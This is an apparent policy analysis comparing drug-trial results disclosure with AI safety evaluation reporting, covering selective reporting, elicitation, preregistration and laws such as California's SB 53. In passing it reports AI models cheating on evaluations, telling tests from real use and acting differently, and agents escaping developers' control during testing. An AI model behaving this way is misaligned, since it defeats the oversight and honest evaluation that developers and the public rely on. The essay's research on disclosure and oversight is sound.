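Europe offers a more hopeful example. In 2018, researchers found that sponsors had reported only 49.5% of the trials due under European rules. The same research group launched a tracker for those trials, and campaigners used it to press politicians and institutions for change. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that research institutions then improved rapidly. A tracker may work mainly by giving campaigners, journalists and legislators a list of names to use. If so, it will do little where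 nobody uses the list.

The American total eventually rose from 64% of trials with results in 2019 to 78% in 2025. Over the same years, the FDA began issuing formal notices and publishing its pre-notices, and many universities hired staff to manage reporting, so the rise can't be credited to the tracker alone. Part of it may also reflect extra time rather than better behaviour. In 2019, no trial on the list could have been more than about 20 months overdue, because the first deadlines under the Final Rule fell in January 2018. By 2025, some sponsors had had an extra seven years to post their results, and results posted seven years late count towards the 78% just as on-time results do.

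## How far does the comparison between drug trials and AI evaluations hold?

Congress and the medical journals designed their rules for drug trials. Most parts of a drug trial have a rough counterpart in an AI safety evaluation, but the two differ in ways that affect which of those rules would work for AI.

| Part of a drug trial | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The developer | The developer usually judges the results as well |
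| Protocol | The test plan and the safety framework | The developer can change both, and the plan is rarely public |
| Primary outcome | The score that the developer compares with a danger threshold | There are often several scores, and the developer weighs them together |
| Placebo group | Human experts or an earlier model doing the same tasks | Some system cards give no comparison |
| Approval by a regulator | The developer's decision to release | Most countries give no regulator a veto |
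| Patients | Users, and anyone a user could harm | Many people at risk never chose to use the model |

The moral argument for disclosure depends partly on who bears the risk. Turner and colleagues thought drug companies owed patients an explanation when the trials they had taken part in went unpublished. Most AI tests have no participants to whom a developer could owe the same explanation. But a patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope of getting better, while a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

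In a few AI studies, as in randomized drug trials, researchers give some people access to a model at random and compare their work with that of people who don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts medical rules to these studies and lists problems that drug researchers seldom face, such as people in the comparison group using AI anyway or the company updating the model during the study.

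### What the FDA can see

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's power to demand tests and refuse approval relies on some convenient facts about drugs:

- The product is a molecule, which is easy to identify.
- Companies can't easily hide a trial, which involves clinics and hospitals as well as the FDA.
- Regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them.
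- There are few enough companies for a regulator to keep track of them.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI fitted these conditions badly, though they didn't rule out a better fit later. Harm is especially hard to measure. A developer can't count biological attacks in a test, for example, so it has to use tasks that stand in for part of an attack and then judge what the scores mean.

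AI's biggest advantage in this comparison is its small number of companies. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. With so few, reporters can notice a missing model card within days. But small numbers also make statistical research harder. Turner and colleagues had dozens of antidepressant trials designed to answer roughly the same question, while AI has only a handful of releases a year, with different tests, which is too little for a similar analysis.

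Because AI models have no approval step, there may be no equivalent of the FDA's files, which exposed the unpublished antidepressant trials. That matters even to people who don't want an FDA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes new national and international institutions, treats approval by regulators as something that could come "in time", after companies have begun sharing their test results.

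A veto also gives companies a reason to finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 on condition of further research. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments (31%). The FDA has other powers over a drug already on the market, but it seems to have much more influence while the company is waiting for its decision.

### Cheap tests of a changing product

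A drug company can't easily repeat a trial. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), each phase needs the FDA's permission, which can take up to 30 days, and researchers use results from earlier phases to design later ones, so the whole process takes years. By comparison, training a frontier model takes months, and an automated test of it may take hours.

AI evaluations are faster and cheaper to run than drug trials, which makes selective reporting both easier to do and easier to catch. A developer can try many prompts, tools and scoring rules in the time a hospital needs to enrol one patient. But an outsider with access to the same model could rerun a suspicious test in a week, whereas an antidepressant trial is usually too slow and expensive to repeat just to check a disputed result.

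Testers also have good reasons to change a test midway, and a rule that banned such changes would make the tests worse. METR could hardly have known in advance how GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat, and sticking to a scoring rule that ignored cheating would have made little sense, so it published the estimates under all three ways of counting. OpenAI had to repair its simulated network while testing GPT-5.3-Codex.

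Developers also keep changing the model itself, whereas a drug has a stable chemical composition. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop about medical AI, warns against taking the drug comparison too far for this reason. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators learn about a drug by combining the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug. With AI, regulators would first have to work out whether two incidents involved the same model with the same tools attached.

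A drug also can't tell that it's in a trial. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A developer could therefore follow its plan exactly, publish every score and still unknowingly mislead people about how its model behaves in real use.

Some details of AI tests are dangerous to publish. A drug trial protocol rarely helps anyone hurt people, but a detailed test question about making a pathogen more infectious might. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold such questions or show them only to a trusted outsider, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many versions of the test they ran and what the model scored on each.

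### When the company hopes to find nothing

The largest difference is in which result the company wants. A company testing an antidepressant wants to find a difference between the drug and placebo, whereas a developer testing an AI model for dangerous abilities usually does better if it finds none, because finding them can mean extra safeguards or a delayed release.

This isn't always true. Customers pay for programming skill, which overlaps with hacking skill, so a developer may be proud of a high score even if the score also worries it. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. But the incentive is strong enough to affect which kinds of bad research people should worry about.

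In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hurt the company, because the drug looks more like the placebo if patients skip doses or staff measure symptoms badly. Carelessness can help the company when it tests a new drug against an established one and tries to show that the new drug isn't much worse. Researchers use this design, called a non-inferiority trial, mainly when giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that "sloppiness" is particularly harmful in these trials, because anything that blurs the difference between the drugs works in the company's favor.

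When a trial finds the same results for a new drug and an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Since 1985, FDA regulations have therefore required the report of such a trial to assess whether the study could have detected a difference. To rule out the possibility that neither drug worked, researchers rely on earlier trials in which the established drug reliably beat a placebo.

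The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. Earlier trials showed that the established drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or by 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA wanted to be confident that reteplase kept at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and reteplase went on the market.

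The equivalent question about an AI test is whether it would have found the dangerous ability if the model had it. The answer often depends on elicitation, which is how well the testers draw out what the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, cites evidence that better prompting or better tools can each raise a model's score enough to rival that of a much larger model.

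Weak elicitation can be a form of selective reporting. Suppose a developer keeps improving its test set-up when scores look implausibly low for a product demonstration, but stops as soon as a danger test gives a reassuring score. By stopping there, it selects what the public will see, even though it never produced a worrying result to hide. A developer that runs out of time misleads its readers just as much, but it would be unfair to call that selective.

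Testing only the version with safeguards has a similar effect. The model may refuse to answer, and the developer can then report a low score even though someone who gets around the refusals could still use the ability. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to test both versions. They note that the version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, as OpenAI's o1 did on two chemical and biological tests, apparently because removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities.

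Drug companies also prefer to find nothing when they look for side effects, so research on side effects may be a better guide to AI than research on benefits. Side effects have been poorly reported. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of 11 studies that compared published with unpublished documents. Readers who relied on journals alone would have missed a median of 64% of the harmful events, with a range of 43% to 100%.

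### Five set-ups and one score

An invented example shows how much a developer can gain by choosing among its results. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at 50% or more of certain hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is exactly 50%. The developer tests it in five set-ups that are equally good at drawing out its ability, with 40 different tasks in each.

Chance alone will make the five scores differ. The usual measure of how far a score strays from the true rate is its standard error:

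standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points

The lowest of five independent scores is, on average, about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. That puts it at roughly 41%.

| What the developer reports | Average reported score | Chance that the reported score is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up, chosen in advance | 50% | 44% |
| The average of all five | 50% | 47% |
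| Only the lowest score | 41% | 94% |
| Only the highest score | 59% | 2% |

A developer that reports only the lowest score will almost always make this model look safe. The reported score is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the other four set-ups can't correct for them. With 20 set-ups, the lowest score would average about 35%.

Because the model is right on the threshold, the honest methods still put it below 50% nearly half the time, so a sensible rule needs a margin. Averaging all 200 tasks gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The developer could decide in advance to call the model safe only if the average is below 43%, about two standard errors under the threshold. This model would then pass by luck about 2% of the time. If the developer instead compared the model's lowest score with the same 43% line, the model would pass about 70% of the time.

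Larger tests reduce the problem. With 400 tasks in each set-up, the lowest score would average about 47%. Using the same tasks in every set-up would probably help too, since the scores would then tend to rise and fall together.

Neither remedy works if some set-ups really do produce lower scores than others. Suppose the model succeeds at 30% of tasks without tools and 50% with them. Running more tasks without tools only gives a more precise estimate of 30%, from which readers learn little about what an attacker with tools could do. The highest score is then the most informative, provided the developer runs enough tasks to be sure it isn't luck. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask for the average, the maximum and the results under other test conditions.

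### Should developers register their plans?

The developer in the example could avoid the problem by registering its rule before it sees any scores. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

Supporters of preregistration say that it separates prediction from hindsight. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media research. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because so few posts are. If researchers use the same data to predict how many times each post will be shared, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish only the more impressive result.

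Hofman and colleagues propose registering the question and the measurements before training a model, and registering again before the final test. They had machine-learning researchers try this on a practice problem, and several might have produced biased results without it. Some evidence also comes from parapsychology, where journals experimented with registration early. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research showing that registered reports in that field had fewer statistically significant results than ordinary articles. One would expect this if registration reduces false findings, but more careful researchers may also be more willing to register.

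Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, thinks openness at the time of reporting can serve the same purpose as preregistration. Researchers would publish their data, materials and code, explain their methods, and show how the results change under other reasonable ones. Rubin gives the example of a woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the one positive result. Anyone who could see all 100 would know she was misleading people, whatever she had planned beforehand. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that statistical conclusions can be valid without preregistration.

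Rubin's argument is persuasive where researchers publish everything, but AI developers seldom do. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers almost never publish the protocol behind a summary of outside red-teaming for weapons risks, or the reasons for the threshold, and some of the material is too dangerous to release. Readers who can't see the 100 tests would benefit from knowing how many the developer planned. Registration would add less if the developer gave a trusted outsider all its test records.

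Rubin also says that a null result, meaning a failure to find an effect, doesn't show that there is no effect. This strengthens the case for caution about AI, because a null result is what developers want to rely on in safety testing.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate about preregistering language-technology research as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that many good studies start with curiosity about a model and no definite hypothesis. For example, researchers studying one multilingual model found that it could transfer knowledge even between languages with different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have listed in advance everything they would find interesting. If preregistration became a mark of quality, supervisors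 might steer students towards safer questions.

This is a fair objection to registering red-teaming, in which people look for whatever they can break. It is a weak objection to registering a test that decides a release, because the developer has already set the question in its safety framework. The developer can explore as much as it likes and still commit to one test that decides the release. Søgaard and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which researchers who depart from their plan relabel the work as exploratory.

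The sceptic's worry about peeking is more serious. The deadline for registering a drug trial depends on when the first patient enrols, but an AI test has no equivalent event. A developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. Even an honest developer will usually have seen scores from earlier versions of the model. Registration is much less useful for AI than for drugs unless someone outside the company can confirm the timing or control the final test. Organisers of machine-learning competitions often control the final test by keeping the answers secret from entrants.

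Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should require it, but acknowledges that researchers in other fields report more stress and longer projects, even though they recommend the practice overall. The burden should be lighter for a developer that tests one model after another, since it can reuse most of its plan. McCaslin and colleagues would also accept a plan that the developer shares privately with a credible outsider, and would allow later changes if the developer discloses them.

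A developer can register a weak test, run it exactly as planned and report the result in full, yet still fail to elicit what the model can do. To judge the elicitation, readers would need to know which tools and how many attempts the model had, and whether the same set-up had ever found the ability being tested in another model.

### Has anyone measured selective reporting in AI safety?

The comparison does not seem to extend to the evidence for selective reporting. Medicine has enough evidence that Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, could review 28 evaluations of how fully researchers report side effects. No comparable study of AI safety evaluations seems to exist, and the claim that developers report these evaluations selectively rests mostly on developers' incentives. Chae and colleagues, for example, write only that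 developers "may engage in selective disclosure".

There is better evidence about tests of general ability, the kind companies use in advertising. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tried several versions of a model on a benchmark and have compared their models' scores with outdated scores for competitors' models. They describe similar behaviour in safety testing mainly as a future possibility, but they list one form of it, reporting results only for models with safeguards in place, among existing problems.

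It is easier to measure how much information is missing than to tell whether developers withheld it because the results were bad. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100. A low score shows that a company discloses little, but not that it would have disclosed more if the results had been better. Google left outside testers' findings on chemical and biological weapons out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and those findings could have been alarming, reassuring or just inconvenient to write up.

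A larger collection of system cards wouldn't settle the question either. The *Evaluation Cards* template, for instance, covers only public information, so it would also omit any test that a developer never disclosed.

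## What do present laws and commitments say about timing?

Before 2026, companies in the United States published system cards because they had promised to, and those promises rarely set deadlines. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a model. New York and Illinois have copied most of its wording. The European Union has its own system, in which developers send the main report to a regulator. None of these rules requires developers to show anyone their results before release.

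### Two pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release and to publish a report on each significant new model more powerful than the best then available. The reports were to include the safety evaluations the companies had run, but the commitments set no deadline for the reports and no penalty for failing to publish them.

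Sixteen companies signed a broader set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They set no date for publishing evaluation results, and promised only general openness about how they were carrying out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information and for details that would increase the risk. Google could therefore insist in 2025 that it was keeping its commitments despite the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

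### California: no later than release day

California's SB 53 is the first law in the United States to set a deadline for disclosing safety evaluations. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have heavier duties.

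A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a major update to an older one. Every covered developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

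Because of the word "concurrently", a developer can publish the report at the same moment it releases the model. Simultaneous publication is of little use for open-weight models, because people can start downloading the weights before they have read the report.

SB 53 defines deployment broadly, as making a model "available to a third party for use", unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it. Calling a model "experimental" makes no difference, so Google's explanation for the missing Gemini card wouldn't work under SB 53. A release to a few customers also seems to count, so OpenAI's duty to report on GPT-5.6 would have begun when it gave the model to around 20 companies in June 2026, about two weeks before the general release. When a company staggers its release, the public can therefore get the report before the general release, even though the law doesn't require that.

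The law is less clear about updates, because it doesn't say how large a modification has to be to require disclosure. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides, so a dispute like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think would depend partly on a rule Google itself wrote.

The content of the report also depends on the framework, because SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests. A developer whose framework doesn't cover a danger may have no assessment of it to summarise. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It has 30 days to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification. It could apparently relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed rule, and disclose the change up to a month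 later.

The law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They may also arrive after a model is released. If staff start using a model the day after one summary is sent, the company could release it two months later, before the next summary is due.

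Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report but face no penalty under this law if they don't. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The law doesn't set a daily fine. A drug sponsor that owed the FDA $12,103 a day would owe more than $1 million after 83 days, but a system card three months late could count as a single violation, just like one a day late. A court could treat the longer delay as more severe.

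### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

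The deadline for the public report in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the same as in SB 53, almost word for word. The differences are mostly in how much control the state has:

- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
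- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.
- The office can write further rules and may consider additional requirements for reporting or publication, so it might be able to demand fuller reports without going back to the legislature.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement saying who owns them and whom the state should contact. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The law sets no daily penalty for a missing safety report.

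Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require outside audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The release-day deadline is again the same, but large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. This should make it easier for researchers to compare models or notice that a company has edited its figures.

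Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks and reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can also give the state a redacted copy.

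An auditor could discover that a developer had left a bad result out of a system card, but probably not until long after the release. A model released in January 2028 might have a successor by the time the first audit was public. The auditor's job is to check compliance, which doesn't necessarily involve retesting the model.

### Europe: a fuller report for a regulator

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to fall under its strictest rules. Developers can meet these rules by following the Code of Practice, which was ready in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign.

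Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report covering its risk assessment and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the European market. Only national security law can justify redactions. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later, which is nearly as long as the public waited for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

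The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories agree to publish a summary of the report only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. The AI Office may get the full report when people are already using the model, and companies don't need its permission to release it. Before trial registries, the FDA also had results from antidepressant trials that the public lacked, but it saw them before it approved a drug.

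The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Even €15 million is many times California's maximum for one violation.

In May 2026, OpenAI presented a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as an explanation of how its practices fit both SB 53 and the European code. The framework later became the basis of a complaint against the company.

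### The White House accord

The federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

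Those deadlines concern the companies' internal work. Auditors could make system cards more reliable if the companies let them compare the cards with the test records, but hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to publishing anything on a particular day.

| Instrument | What the developer discloses | To whom | Trigger and deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Report including safety evaluations | Public | Significant new model; no deadline | None |
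| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety framework and how the company applies it | Public, with more detail for governments where appropriate | Framework by February 2025; no deadline for results | None |
| SB 53, California, from January 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Public | New or substantially modified model; by deployment | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | State, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
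| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | As in California | Public; state for internal use | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule for internal use | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | Public; state for internal use | By deployment; audit report within 30 days of receipt | $1 million, then $3 million |
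| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Full model report | AI Office; public summary where necessary | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No publication deadline among those announced | – | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | None announced |

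### On time, but was it complete?

The two best-known complaints under SB 53 so far are about system cards that came out on time. The Midas Project made both complaints and also questioned the Deep Think release.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it released the model, 5 February 2026. It had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment. If so, the release could be illegal even though the card was published on time, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

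OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, which said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and therefore didn't need the safeguards.

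OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant. But it published its interpretation in the same document where it relied on that interpretation to release a model, so outsiders had no chance to question it before the release. They also can't easily tell whether the interpretation clarified the framework or changed it. Under SB 53, a material change would have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

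The second complaint, in September, covered three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model and assign it one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that the system cards for all three releases contain no tiers and no sections corresponding to the four dangers. OpenAI had again published the system cards for the two full releases on time.

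OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, where the two frameworks overlap. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the newer framework but left out the result, its report lacked information that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI made no such assessment, it seems not to have followed its framework. OpenAI did disclose that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. That is useful evidence about loss of control, and arguably more informative than a rating from one to three, but it is not the rating OpenAI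 had promised.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are". A company can therefore get into trouble by promising too much. Other developers' lawyers have presumably noticed that OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by writing a vaguer framework.

SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated five days after the public launch. If the model is above the computing threshold and the company hadn't posted the required information elsewhere, that looks like a breach of the release-day rule. This breach would be much easier to prove, though it has attracted less attention.

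### Has anyone enforced the law?

No regulator appears to have acted publicly on either of the Midas Project's complaints. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken OpenAI to court, but over a different matter.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November, the department announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

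The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. However, the lawsuit is about how OpenAI ran its tests, so it shouldn't count as enforcement of the duty to publish results.

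The complaint shows how little the state may learn from routine reports. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, even a prosecutor with a subpoena struggled to get details that readers of system cards cannot demand.

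OpenAI may not have had to report most of those 80 episodes as critical safety incidents, because SB 53 limits the term to four situations. The first two are death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, and death or bodily injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's database may not fit any of the four.

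SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence about how California will enforce it. The FDA took more than 13 years to issue its first formal notice under the 2007 law on trial results, and still seems never to have fined anyone under it. California has the advantage of needing to watch only a few developers, whose releases make the news.

### Trust, but how much verification?

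In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on how California should put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's basic design. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that the state can use to design better rules later.

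The report treats several early choices as especially important, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urges California to build up its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. One member of the report's writing group now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. One of the advisers has since joined OpenAI.

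The law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say, although Ziosi and colleagues describe it as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. It makes false statements illegal, protects certain employees who report violations, and requires companies to keep unredacted documents. These provisions would help an investigator who already suspected a problem, but the law doesn't require officials to check system cards against test records or outsiders to repeat any tests. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were.

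According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but SB 53 left both out.

Verification is not enough unless the state can act on what it finds. SB 53 lets California fine a company for hiding a dangerous result, but it doesn't let the state stop the release of a model whose dangers the company has honestly reported. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has no emergency response, and argues that any federal version should give experts the legal authority to move quickly when a catastrophe is imminent.

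OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, the state published further recommendations, including baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies, broader incident reporting, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so at least some outside checks would happen before release. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so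 the legislature and the next governor will decide whether these recommendations become law.

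## When should results be disclosed, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety results by the day they release a model. That day is easy to identify, but other schedules would give some people the results while they could still do more about them.

The schedules are easier to compare using a hypothetical model whose training ends on day 0. Staff start using it on day 10, a few outside partners get a limited preview on day 40, and the general release is on day 60. The developer ships a major update on day 100. In this example, a late deadline is 30 days after release, advance notice is 14 days, and a government gets its confidential report 30 days before release.

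| Schedule | Who gets what | Days since internal use began | Latest start for a four-week outside test | Results for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After release, by a fixed deadline | Public: results on day 90 | 80 | Day 62 | Day 130 |
| On release day | Public: results on day 60 | 50 | Day 32 | Day 100 |
| A set time before release | Public: results on day 46 | 36 | Day 18 | Day 86 |
| Government first, public later | Government: results on day 30; public: results on day 90 | 20 for the government, 80 for the public | Day 2 | Day 70 for the government, day 130 for the public |
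| Plan before testing, results by release | Public: plan on day 0, results on day 60 | 50 for the results | Day 32 | Day 100 |

The four-week test matches the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The start dates are optimistic because they leave no time for writing up the results.

### A deadline after release

A deadline on day 90 places very little burden on the developer because it never delays a launch. Outside evaluators can begin on day 62, two days after the general release, and still finish on time. They would also test the model that people use.

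Evaluators would need more than an ordinary customer account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a commercial model's safeguards can hide what it can do, and that request limits can leave evaluators with too few results to draw statistical conclusions.

By day 90, it is too late for a customer to use the report to decide whether to start using the model, though they can still stop. The update makes this worse, since the published results describe the version in use for only 10 of the 70 days from day 60 to day 130 (days 90 to 100). A fixed deadline is still better than none, because outsiders can at least tell when a report is late.

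### Release day

If the report comes out on day 60, a business can read the results before it signs a contract, and the report can describe the version on sale. The developer can keep testing the model and correcting the report until then, so this schedule shouldn't delay the launch much. But critics get no chance to object before the release.

How much notice the public gets depends on which release triggers the duty to disclose. If the limited preview on day 40 triggers it, as seems to be the case under California's law, the public has 20 days to read the report before the general release. Counting the preview looks like one of the least burdensome improvements available, because it gives outsiders advance notice without adding a waiting period.

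Anthropic has already published a report at the preview stage. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, when the company was offering the model only to partners who would use it to defend important software. It was Anthropic's first card for a model that it wasn't making generally available. Fortune (2026) reported the first general release of a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days later. Fable 5 was a new model with its own card, so the April results could give people only a rough idea of what was coming.

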